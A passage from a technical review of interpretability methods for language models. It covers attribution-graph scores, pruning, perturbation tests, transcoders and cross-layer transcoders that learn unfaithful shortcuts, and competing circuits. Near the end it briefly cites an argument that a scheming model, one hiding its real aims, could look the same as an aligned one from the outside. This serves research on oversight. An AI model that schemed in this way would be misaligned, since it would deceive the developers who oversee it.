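Both scores start by taking the absolute values of the edges into each node and dividing them by their sum, so that each node's input shares add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. If Â is the matrix of shares, the influences are the entries of

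B = Â + Â² + Â³ + …

The replacement score is the total influence of the tokens. Every path traced back from the output ends at a token or an error node, so this is 1 minus the total influence of the error nodes. The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node, it takes the share of input that does not come from errors, and it averages these shares with each node weighted by its influence:

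completeness = Σ influence(v) · (1 − error share of v) / Σ influence(v)

In the example below, the sums cover the features and the output, whose own influence is set at 1.

One of Ameisen and colleagues' test prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Here is a much simplified graph for it, with invented shares:

| Node | Sources of its input | Influence on the output |
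|---|---|---|
| Output "DAG" | 50% "say D", 30% "digital", 20% error | 1 |
| Feature "say D" | 70% "digital", 30% error | 0.5 |
| Feature "digital" | 90% the token "Digital", 10% error | 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65 |

The token's influence is 0.65 × 0.9, so the replacement score is 0.59. Completeness is (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.65 × 0.9) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.65) = 0.81. A feature that gets 10% of its input from errors lowers completeness only slightly, but it reduces the influence of every path through it by 10%.

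The gap between the completeness and replacement scores grows with the length of the paths. Per-layer transcoders often produce chains of near-identical features that amplify each other, whereas a CLT has one feature that writes to many layers. Suppose a second "digital" feature sits between the original and the rest of the graph and gets 80% of its input from the original and 20% from errors. Completeness falls only from 0.81 to 0.80, but the replacement score falls from 0.59 to 0.47.

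Ameisen and colleagues' own example shows the same pattern. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", they compare graphs from a CLT and from per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features:

| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Both graphs would pass a completeness threshold of 0.75, but only the CLT's would pass a replacement threshold of 0.5. These scores come from one prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues also found that switching to a CLT improved the scores more, on average, than any other change of method.

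Path length may explain most of the difference. If each node gets a share c of its input from non-error nodes and a typical path has L steps, the replacement score is roughly c to the power L. For another prompt, about capital cities, the average path length was 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Using the completeness scores as c gives 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 for per-layer transcoders, close to the actual replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The agreement may be partly luck, since the lengths and scores come from different prompts. But it suggests that the CLT's advantage comes mostly from having fewer steps, not from explaining more of each step. Shorter paths are easier to follow, but they are misleading if the original model takes the intermediate steps.

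Summing absolute values can also hide a large error. Suppose two features contribute +10 and −10 to a node and an error term contributes +2. The features cancel, so the node's net input comes entirely from the error. But the error is only 2/22 of the absolute total, so the node counts as 91% explained.

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, and the error term doesn't count what this leaves unexplained. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. When the model answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the label "B" but doesn't show how the model chose 1945. Better transcoders would raise the scores of such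 graphs without explaining why the model attends where it does.

A low score can be a useful warning. Ameisen and colleagues studied a model's refusal of a malware request disguised with odd spelling and capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

### What pruning removes

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To make it readable, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the top ones until these account for a chosen share of the total, 80% by default. They then prune the edges in a similar way, keeping 98% of the remaining influence. They call these thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to interpret.

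Removed nodes count as errors in a pruned graph's replacement and completeness scores. In the "DAG" example, removing "say D" would lower the replacement score from 0.59 to 0.27 and completeness from 0.81 to 0.44, although the transcoder hasn't changed.

For another acronym prompt, they report the effect of four node thresholds:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
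| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Early pruning lowers the score only slightly. Going from 236 nodes to 137 lowers it by 0.04, or 0.0004 per node. Going from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12, or about 0.004 per node, ten times as much.

On a weighted average, the 27-node graph leaves 42% of the input to its nodes unexplained. The largest graph already leaves 13% unexplained, and the other 29 percentage points come from features and tokens that the transcoder identified but pruning removed. The loss is probably worse for whole paths. If the typical path still had 2.3 steps, the replacement score would be about 0.58^2.3 = 0.29, so less than a third of the influence on the output could be traced from the prompt to the answer.

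The missing nodes can include ones that decide between two answers. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. Features for the planned word carried only a small share of the influence on the output. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that most of the influence runs through features that promote either article. But setting the planning features to zero made models worse at choosing "an", so pruning by influence could remove features that help choose the right article while keeping those that produce one.

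By default, graphs of every size omit features that are inactive on the prompt, even if their suppression matters. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found that known names suppress "can't answer" features. Understanding why a model makes up an answer requires knowing why those features are off.

Published diagrams usually simplify the pruned graph further by grouping related features and leaving out ones that seem dull but are necessary. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score these diagrams, so the completeness scores in the table apply to the interactive graphs, not to the diagrams most readers will remember.

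### Perturbing the model and its replacement

Because the local replacement model matches the original by construction, a test has to change something and compare how the two models respond. In the squaring example, the outputs match when x is 3, but increasing x to 4 shows that the transcoder has the wrong rule. Ameisen and colleagues ran several tests of this kind on the 18-layer model.

In one experiment, the researchers switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the later features changed in the original model. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. A feature's influence along all paths also predicted its effect on the model's output better than its direct edge to the output or its activation did.

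The 0.72 correlation is encouraging, but the test is lenient in two ways. It compares absolute sizes, so a pair can count as a success even if the graph shows one feature exciting the other when it actually inhibits it. And because attention stays frozen, the experiment is almost certain to confirm direct effects between features, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. The uncertain claims are about indirect effects, where one feature changes a second, which changes a third. A correlation computed only for pairs of features without a direct edge would be more informative.

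Hanna and Ameisen tested one such indirect effect. In their graphs, planning features such as "accountant" activate features for saying "a" or "an", which promote the right article. Boosting the planning features greatly improved performance on prompts where the model had failed to say "an". When they froze all the other features, so only direct effects remained, boosting hurt performance as often as it helped. This is good evidence that the intermediate features matter.

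A broader test compares the local replacement model with the original after the same perturbation. Ameisen and colleagues changed an activation in both models, with attention frozen in both, and measured the resulting change at each later layer. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Predicting no change would give an error of 1. The two figures are consistent with the local replacement model predicting a change of the right size but about 37 degrees away from the true direction, since the normalised error for vectors of equal length is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

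The discrepancies grow considerably over later layers. The direction gradually becomes less accurate, and the size can be badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size errors occur because the frozen normalisation no longer limits the size of large vectors. An effect that a graph predicts one layer later is therefore more reliable than one it predicts ten layers later, even though both models produce identical outputs when unperturbed.

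The dictionaries also compare differently on these tests than on replacement score. Larger CLTs match the original model's top prediction more often, but their responses to perturbations are slightly less faithful in direction and much less faithful in size. CLTs and per-layer transcoders have comparable cosine similarities, despite the large gap in replacement score. Per-layer transcoders have a lower normalised error one layer after the perturbation, though errors then build up slightly faster in the largest ones.

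The individual case studies use less demanding tests. Ameisen and colleagues usually perturb a group of features at once, often pushing them to negative values instead of zero, and choose the range of layers where the effect on the output is largest. They then check whether other features move in the expected direction. This can show that the group matters, but it only weakly tests how much each edge in the graph contributes.

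### Comparing figures from 2026

By late 2026, several groups had published scores for transcoders on open models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents software for training CLTs and reports results on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Zhuo and colleagues compare four ways of choosing which CLT features are active in Qwen3-8B-Base, and the table shows their best result. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses per-layer transcoders to study how Qwen-3 models store and retrieve facts from earlier conversations.

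| Study | Explained variance | Replacement | Completeness | Same top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 0.885 | 0.61 (one prompt) | 0.80 (one prompt) | 50% |
| Draye and colleagues | 0.7–0.8 | about 0.8 | about 0.95 | |
| Zhuo and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.90 | |
| Mao and colleagues | | | | 97.3–98.7% |

(The explained variance for Ameisen and colleagues is 1 minus their normalised error, which assumes that they divide by the variance.)

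The table doesn't support a ranking. Draye and colleagues' replacement score is much higher than Zhuo and colleagues', although their CLTs explain about the same share of the variance. Draye and colleagues used models with fewer layers (12 in GPT-2 small and 16 in Llama-3.2-1B, against 36 in Zhuo and colleagues' Qwen3-8B), so errors can enter at fewer points. The prompts may also differ in difficulty. One of Draye and colleagues' example graphs, with a replacement score of 0.77, is for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', whose next token is easier to predict than the rare, uncertain tokens that Zhuo and colleagues selected.

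Differences in code may also make completeness hard to compare. Zhuo and colleagues' replacement score is almost the same as the "telephone" prompt's, but their completeness is 0.10 higher. Longer paths in a deeper model could explain this, and so could a difference in the code. Tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so a program must either skip them or treat them as fully explained. Treating them as fully explained would raise completeness in the "DAG" example from 0.81 to 0.87 and leave the replacement score unchanged.

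Some studies use the same names for different quantities. *DifFRACT* measures completeness by how closely the contributions in a pruned graph, including those from error terms, add up to the target feature's input. A transcoder that explained nothing would therefore get a perfect result before pruning. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the scores from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, which credit only features that someone has grouped. Grouping more features raises the scores without changing the transcoder.

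Mao and colleagues' 97.3–98.7% agreement looks far better than 50%, but their test may have included the error terms. They say they based their graphs on the local replacement model, which includes those terms, but don't specify whether the agreement test included them too. The average KL divergence was between 0.0004 and 0.0026 nats, which would be remarkably low for transcoders replacing every MLP without them. With the error terms included, agreement should be perfect apart from rounding, which could explain the mismatches on two to four of 150 prompts that these percentages imply. The high agreement could also be due to easy prompts, since each prompt ends just before a word in a fixed template and the study sets no upper limit on the model's confidence.

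Whether the test included the error terms affects one of their conclusions. In the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), they detected no circuits for extracting facts or for answering from memory. They argue that poor transcoders can't be the reason, because the replacement model agreed with the original on 98.7% of prompts. If the test included the error terms, agreement would have been nearly perfect even with poor transcoders, and this argument would fail.

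Comparisons within a study avoid most of these problems, but the ranking can still depend on the measure. Among Zhuo and colleagues' four CLTs, the one using JumpReLU (which activates a feature only above a learned threshold) explains the least variance, 68%, but has the second-best replacement score, 0.589. They attribute this to its larger number of active features, 452 per token against 360 or fewer for the others, which gives influence more routes through the graph. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports a similar result for SAEs that describe whole conversation turns. A nested design reconstructed single tokens slightly worse than an ordinary SAE, but it produced better graph scores than combining the ordinary SAE's features afterwards.

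Results differ most between measures when transcoders are compared with the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues set weakly active neurons to zero and found that transcoders clearly beat neurons on every measure they tried. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) got the same result on Gemma 3 4B when they kept only the most active neurons. They then trained a single linear map to correct each pruned MLP's output. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but still left much more variance unexplained. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. That is plausible, but they trained the correction partly to reduce KL, which transcoders normally aren't trained to do, so part of the neurons' KL advantage may come from the training objective.

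With 10 to 100 active features, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders get a higher replacement score than the neurons, but TopK transcoders do not. A graph that includes every neuron trivially gets the maximum replacement score of 1.0, because it has no error nodes.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) avoids error nodes by changing what the graph explains. It uses transcoders to capture how a reasoning model differs from its base model, and its graphs explain text generated by the base model with these transcoders added. These graphs have no reconstruction error to account for, because the transcoders are part of the model that generated the text. Explaining the reasoning model's own text would require error nodes. Without them, how much the graphs show about the reasoning model depends on how closely the combined model matches it, which can't be measured from the graphs.

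## Accurate reconstruction by a different mechanism

A transcoder so accurate that the replacement model almost never differed from the original would pass any threshold, but it could still use a different mechanism from the original model's. Several experiments in which the researchers knew the right mechanism show why.

### From matching outputs to matching steps

The argument for relying on a strict threshold runs as follows:

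1. The explanation's outputs match the model's almost perfectly on the test inputs.
2. An explanation that matches this well on the test inputs also matches on all the other inputs that the claim covers.
3. Two systems that give the same outputs on all these inputs compute them by the same steps.
4. Therefore, the explanation uses the model's steps.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, some tests of explanations assume an even stronger version of premise 3, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Olah's comparison with sorting algorithms shows that this is false when taken literally.

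On a weaker and more plausible view, an explanation that is both accurate and small probably describes the model's own steps. Accuracy alone does not justify that conclusion, because a lookup table with an entry for every input can imitate any system. But such a table has to be enormous, and a small explanation has far fewer ways to match a complicated model on many varied inputs.

L0, the usual measure of size for SAEs and transcoders, makes a lookup table look tiny because only one entry is active at a time. Training that rewards a low L0 can therefore favour a lookup table over the model's real mechanism.

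### A transcoder that memorises one data point

Olah built a simple example in which the original layer computes the absolute value of each entry of its input. Two neurons per entry are enough, because

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. In the training data, each entry is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly these neurons.

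Olah then made about 5% of the training examples identical. The repeated example, p, has 1 in its first three entries and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognises p and outputs all of p at once, although the original layer treats p like any other input. A simplified version of this feature is

output = p · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

At p, the sum is 3, so the feature outputs exactly p and the error is zero. If x₁ drops to 0.9, the layer outputs 0.9, 1 and 1, but the feature outputs 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. No threshold on the error at p can detect this difference.

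Such a feature forms only if the training data repeats an example and the training penalises active features. The layer's own method needs three active features on p, and the memorised version needs one. If p makes up 5% of the data, memorising it reduces the average number of active features per example by 0.1. Olah found that the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty matters, so heavier repetition can make up for a weaker penalty.

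Both conditions probably hold for transcoders trained on ordinary text, which contains many repeated passages. But language models memorise text too, and a feature for a passage the model has memorised would be correct. Finding a feature for a particular passage therefore isn't enough to show that the transcoder is wrong.

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, raising x₁ in the original layer raises only the first output. In the transcoder, it raises all three. Olah therefore added a penalty to the training objective:

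penalty = ‖J(layer) − J(transcoder)‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. For the simplified feature, it is 6, because six entries that should be 0 are 1. Computing full Jacobians is expensive, so Olah multiplies both by the same random vector and compares the results, which gives the same answer on average up to a constant factor. With this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared, though some of the other features remained slightly off.

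The remedy has limits, and Olah presents all of this as preliminary. A transcoder can get around it with a feature that is barely active but very steep. For example, ReLU(100x − 99.99) outputs only 0.01 when x is 1, but its slope there is 100. Such a feature changes the Jacobian a lot but adds little to a penalty based on how active features are. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also take part in other features, its Jacobian will contain small side effects of this sharing, and Olah thinks a transcoder shouldn't reproduce them. Researchers would therefore still have to decide how close the match should be.

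Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how closely transcoders' Jacobians match those of the MLPs they replace in real models, using six Gemma Scope transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the transcoders' cosine similarity to the MLP's Jacobian was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of a small set of the MLP's own neurons. Nearly all of the transcoders' similarity came from features that closely resemble single neurons. The remaining features accounted for a similarity of only about 0.1, except in the last few layers. This is a bad sign, because people train transcoders hoping to find something clearer than neurons, and the features that differ from neurons do little to match how the layer responds to small changes.

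### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

Olah's transcoder goes wrong within one layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows how a CLT can misrepresent the order of steps across layers. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The network has two MLP layers:

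- The first layer computes e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1). Exactly one of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The same goes for g and h with c and d.
- The second layer computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

A CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders, trained on all 16 possible inputs, both reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly. The per-layer transcoders read e, f, g and h to compute i, as the network does. The CLT had no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table, with one feature for each of the four input combinations that make the whole statement true. These features wrote the final answer directly.

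A circuit drawn from this CLT would show the inputs causing the answer in one step, with e, f, g and h as by-products. But the real network cannot compute the answer without the second-layer neuron.

The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut in two ways. First, when the statement is true, the two-step method uses three active features, one for each XOR and one for the AND, while the lookup table uses only one. Second, a CLT feature that writes to many layers is penalised less than separate features that each write to one layer. The usual penalty depends on the length of all the feature's output vectors joined into one long vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of 16 layers, the joined vector has length √16 = 4, while 16 separate features would have a total length of 16. A TopK CLT has no such penalty, so its features can write to extra layers without being penalised.

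Lookup tables become impractical for harder problems. With 20 pairs of inputs instead of two, the two-step method needs 41 features, while a lookup table needs one for each of the 2²⁰ true combinations, or about a million. The researchers accept that their toy network may not be representative for this reason. But a CLT only has to handle the text it is trained on, so it doesn't have to tabulate everything a model could do, and a shortcut for common or memorised passages may need few features.

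### Evidence from GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen

The evidence that CLTs skip steps in real language models is only indirect. The researchers trained CLTs and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. One would expect this if the CLT's early features were performing computation that the model does in later layers.

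One would also expect this if the CLT were working as intended, because single early features would replace chains of near-identical ones and the late layers would need fewer features of their own.

The pattern also looks different in a larger model, the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. Zhuo and colleagues found that their CLT for this model has the most active features in layer 16 (14.4 per token) and the fewest in the last layer (0.9). Across layers 5 to 27, the number of active features tracks how hard each layer is to reconstruct, with a correlation of 0.85. The first layers have more active features than their difficulty would suggest, such as 13.8 in layer 3. Zhuo and colleagues think this is because early features can write to later layers with little extra penalty. The incentive therefore seems real, but in this model it is only one of several influences.

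For Gemma 2 2B, the CLT study compared attribution graphs from a published CLT and from published per-layer transcoders on several dozen prompts. Nearly all the direct contributions to the top prediction came from the first two layers in the CLT graphs, but they came about equally from all layers in the per-layer transcoder graphs. The CLT and the transcoders came from different developers, so other differences in training could have contributed. A CLT also attributes a feature's effects in later layers to the layer where the feature starts, which shifts credit towards early layers even when the CLT is right.

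Their most informative case concerns the MIT License, a standard software licence that Gemma has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer transcoders suggest that two kinds of features combine to produce this prediction. One kind promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes another such verb. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb-list features and looks like pure memorisation.

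To check whether the verb-list features are real, the researchers pushed them to negative values in the model, which then predicted "selling". The same change had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The features were also active at the expected places in 11 of 20 new prompts containing verb lists, and in none of 20 control prompts. This is decent evidence that Gemma has a general mechanism for verb lists that the CLT missed. It is weaker evidence about how much the mechanism contributes to this prediction, because a feature that normally matters little can still have an effect when pushed to a negative value. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT's account of this passage could be the correct one.

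### Dictionaries that reconstruct better with the wrong features

SAEs make a less risky claim than transcoders, but they can also get a better score by learning the wrong features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this happens when the chosen L0 is lower than the true number of active features.

Suppose a model represents "legal text" and "software licence" as perpendicular directions of length 1. Half of the texts are ordinary legal texts, which activate only the first direction, and half are software licences, which activate both. If an SAE can use only one feature per text, the correct dictionary reconstructs the ordinary texts perfectly but has a squared error of 1 on the licences, for an average of 0.5. A dictionary with one feature for "legal text" and another for "legal text plus software licence" has no error, so it passes any threshold, including those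 that the correct dictionary fails.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with artificial activations made from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active at a time. SAEs trained with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every SAE feature included parts of other features that tend to occur with it. The SAE's squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features limited to the same L0. With an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the true features, although the features they learned hardly resembled the true ones.

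In a smaller experiment, an SAE with an L0 of 1.8 started at the correct solution, where an average of 2 features were truly active. Training moved it away from the correct features. A wrong solution therefore scores better on the training objective than the correct one, so better optimisation wouldn't help.

An L0 that is too high also mixes features, though many of the SAE's features remain correct. The common practice of comparing SAEs at equal L0 can mislead, because if the shared L0 is too low, the SAE with the lower error may mix features more. Setting L0 correctly isn't always enough either. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs matched the L0 of the data and explained most of the variance, but still missed most of the true features.

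To find a suitable L0 for a real model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how strongly the SAE's feature directions overlap with arbitrary activations. Most features should be irrelevant to any given token, so a strong overlap suggests that the directions contain parts of other features. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the overlap rises sharply when L0 falls below about 200. SAEs also perform best on sparse probing around this L0. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

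It is encouraging that the two measures agree, but an L0 of 200 should not become the new fixed setting. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, which suggests that different features have different ideal settings. Some of these models' features may also not be single directions, unlike the features in the artificial data.

### Several circuits that pass the same test

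Circuits use the model's own components, so they can't invent a feature the way a transcoder can. But many circuits may pass the same test. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on logical functions so they could list every candidate explanation. They found that the usual criteria didn't single out one explanation at any stage. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and researchers could also interpret a single circuit as different combinations of logic gates.

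*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem in GPT-2. It searched for circuits that can do a task with every other edge set to zero, and penalized reusing edges from circuits already found. For IOI, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both rank the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt, but they share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits combined. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

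Repeating the search 20 times gave circuits with an average of 929 edges and an accuracy of 99.6%. Together they used 7,382 edges, almost a quarter of the model's total, but only 11 edges were in all 20 circuits. Chen and colleagues also found low overlap on eight other tasks. They conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to account for a behaviour and that researchers shouldn't call it "the" mechanism.

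Their explanation is that each edge adds a little to one answer's lead over the other, and many different sets of edges add up to nearly the same total. Suppose five edges add 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to Mary's lead over John. The fifth edge alone gives a lead of 5, as do the first and fourth together and the second and third together. These three circuits share no edges, but they all output Mary.

In this example, the full model's lead is 15, so each circuit keeps only a third of it. They all pass because the test checks only which name is ahead. A stricter measure would reject them, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that stricter measures reduce the number of rival circuits. With another search method, Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an overlap of 0.06 when the search optimised the task itself and 0.34 when it minimised KL divergence from the full model. But two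 circuits with an overlap of 0.34 still differ substantially. If some edges count against the right name, different circuits can match the full lead exactly. For example, three edges that contribute +3, +3 and −3 give a lead of 3, and so does either of the first two alone.

Two of Chen and colleagues' own results count against the idea that the model contains many separate mechanisms for IOI. First, all 20 circuits share 11 edges, which would be very unlikely if the circuits were unrelated. Those edges alone solve more than 90% of the prompts, so most of the other 900 or so edges in each circuit add little accuracy. Second, when the researchers removed the first of the two IOI circuits from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, although 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. The model should have kept working if the second circuit were an independent mechanism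 used in normal operation.

Chen and colleagues then reduced the 11 edges to three, which still solve 86.7% of the prompts. These edges form a single path from the input through the first MLP and head 7 in layer 10 to the output. This head is one of those that Wang and colleagues found to lower the score of the name they attend to. The three-edge circuit removes the inputs that determine where the head attends, so it should attend equally to all the words so far. It would then lower the score of the name that occurs twice about twice as much as the score of the correct name, leaving the correct name with the higher score.

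If this interpretation is right, the circuit gets the answer from a head that works against the answer in the full model. It would pass an 80% accuracy threshold through a mechanism the model doesn't use. One could test this interpretation with prompts in which both names occur equally often.

Without these three edges, the search found no good circuit for IOI as a whole, but found good circuits for each name order separately. Chen and colleagues take this to show that the edges aren't essential. But when the order is fixed, the correct answer is always the first name mentioned or always the second. A circuit could succeed by copying the name from that position, without checking which name is repeated, so these circuits may have solved an easier task.

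*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives a different reason not to count each circuit as a separate mechanism. For its copying task, the researchers searched for circuits on four groups of tokens, ranging from very common to very rare, and on a control group. They ran three searches per group in each of five models, which produced 75 circuits. These circuits differ in structure, and those for rare tokens are larger. But edges found with only one group of tokens also helped with the others. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

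The researchers also swapped internal activations between prompts from different groups and found that the activations were interchangeable. They conclude that the search was picking different edges from the same computation. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablations had already shown that copying and answering from memory used different components, and the tests detected the difference. The study doesn't rule out differences at a finer level, such as individual features within a component.

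### Does a different mechanism matter if the outputs agree?

Olah gives a reason to think that a transcoder's mechanism can't differ too much from the model's. Each transcoder has to predict the true output of its layer, so it replaces the model one step at a time. If two sorting algorithms had the same contents in memory after every step, they would probably be the same algorithm.

This is a good argument for per-layer transcoders, though it leaves room for shortcuts within a layer, such as the memorising feature. It is much weaker for CLTs. In the XOR network, the CLT also matched every layer's output, but it went wrong by computing the second layer's output from the original inputs instead of from the first layer's output. A program could likewise match every stage of a sorting algorithm by computing each one directly from the unsorted list. To rule this out, a test has to check where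 each step gets its information as well as what it produces.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun et al., 2024) addresses a related worry about end-to-end SAEs. If an SAE is trained only to preserve the model's final output, the model might compute that output in an importantly different way, even though its weights stay the same. Braun and colleagues therefore tried a second version that also has to keep the activations in later layers close to their original values. This makes a different computation less likely, but the SAE may then use features to represent details that don't affect the output.

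One reader of the CLT study argued that a circuit with the wrong steps is a problem only if it makes wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested checking this by giving the XOR network inputs other than +1 and −1. The researchers agreed that this would be a useful test but not that it would settle the matter. Two systems can multiply every pair of numbers correctly and still work differently, for example if one uses repeated addition and the other uses long multiplication.

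A tidier version of the CLT's one-step explanation of the XOR network has four features, such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), one for each combination that makes the statement true. The sum of these features equals the network's final output, i, for every input in which a, b, c and d all lie between −1 and 1, not just for the original 16, so even a million tests in that range would find no error. The two differ only outside that range. For example, if a is 1.5, b is −1.5, and c and d are 0, the network gives 1 and the explanation gives 0.

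Yet the two respond differently to a change inside the network. When i is 1 because e and g are both 1, setting e to 0 in the real network changes i to 0. In the one-step explanation, i doesn't depend on e, so i stays at 1. Anyone who wants to edit the model, or to know whether it computes intermediate results, needs the two-step explanation.

The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks. If "predictions" include what happens when someone changes the model's internal activations, most differences in mechanism will lead to some wrong prediction. If they include only outputs on ordinary inputs, two explanations can predict equally well but describe different mechanisms.

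Current replacement models may not be accurate enough for this question to arise. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses formal verification to compare GPT-2 with two replacement networks on all changes to a sentence's token vectors within a small, set range. It proves that both replacements differ substantially from GPT-2 at every layer. Premise 2, that a match on the test inputs extends to other inputs, is therefore doubtful for these networks, even for inputs close to the tested ones.

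### Tests that can separate rival explanations

Perturbation tests, like those Ameisen and colleagues ran, are the most direct way to separate rival explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) defends this kind of test but questions matching outputs. In a well-known example, a CLT graph suggests that a model names the capital of Texas by first activating a feature for Texas. When researchers replace that feature with one for California, the original model answers "Sacramento". The features come from the CLT but the original model produces the answer, so a CLT with the wrong mechanism would tend to predict effects that don't occur.

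To detect skipped steps, the CLT study recommends breaking the connection between two layers. The behaviour should survive if both layers merely strengthen the same feature, but fail if the later layer needs the earlier layer's result, as in the XOR network. This test is easy to run in a hand-built network, where every value has its own direction. In a language model, researchers would first have to find the direction that carries the intermediate result, and a CLT that skips the step gives them no feature to start from. Comparing the CLT's graph with one from per-layer transcoders can suggest where to look, as it did for the verb lists.

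Such tests don't always clearly favor one circuit. The blog post *poking and editing the circuits* compares two circuits in a tiny network that computes XOR. Both match the network on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the usual range. When the author set components shared by the network and the circuit to other normal values, one circuit predicted the network's response slightly better. Setting them to extreme values hardly helped, since most circuits passed because the neurons' outputs level off at large inputs.

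The author also changed components outside the circuits, which shouldn't affect the behaviour if a circuit is complete. Setting these components to normal values had little effect, but extreme values changed the network's output so much that every circuit failed. One could conclude that all the circuits are incomplete, or that the values were too unrealistic to count. Researchers therefore also have to choose the range of values to test before they can say which explanation has the right mechanism.

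## How accurate an explanation needs to be

Most published thresholds are based on convention, earlier work or the best score a method can reach, none of which establishes how much error is acceptable. That depends on what the unexplained part of a model might contain and what the explanation is for, and researchers disagree about both.

### The case for explaining nearly everything

Leo Gao of OpenAI argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the field should still try to understand neural networks fully. One reason is that several hypotheses can fit the same behaviour. A model that shares its developers' aims may look just like one that is scheming, which means hiding different aims until it can act on them. Gao compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and studying the mechanism to using a real debugger, which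 often exposes several false assumptions at once. His other reason is that future models will probably look very different from today's, and people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

Gao doesn't name a score at which a model counts as understood. He wants researchers to keep moving to harder tests, and says that every current method scores exactly zero on the hardest ones they can think of. In one demanding test, researchers predict a feature's activity from a written description alone, then run the model on the predictions.

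He cites his team's circuits in weight-sparse models as a sign of progress. These circuits explain behaviours about as complex as IOI with roughly six neurons and attention channels (single entries of a head's internal vectors), while the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 1,664 channels in total. He acknowledges that the comparison is harder because his team trained new models to be simple.

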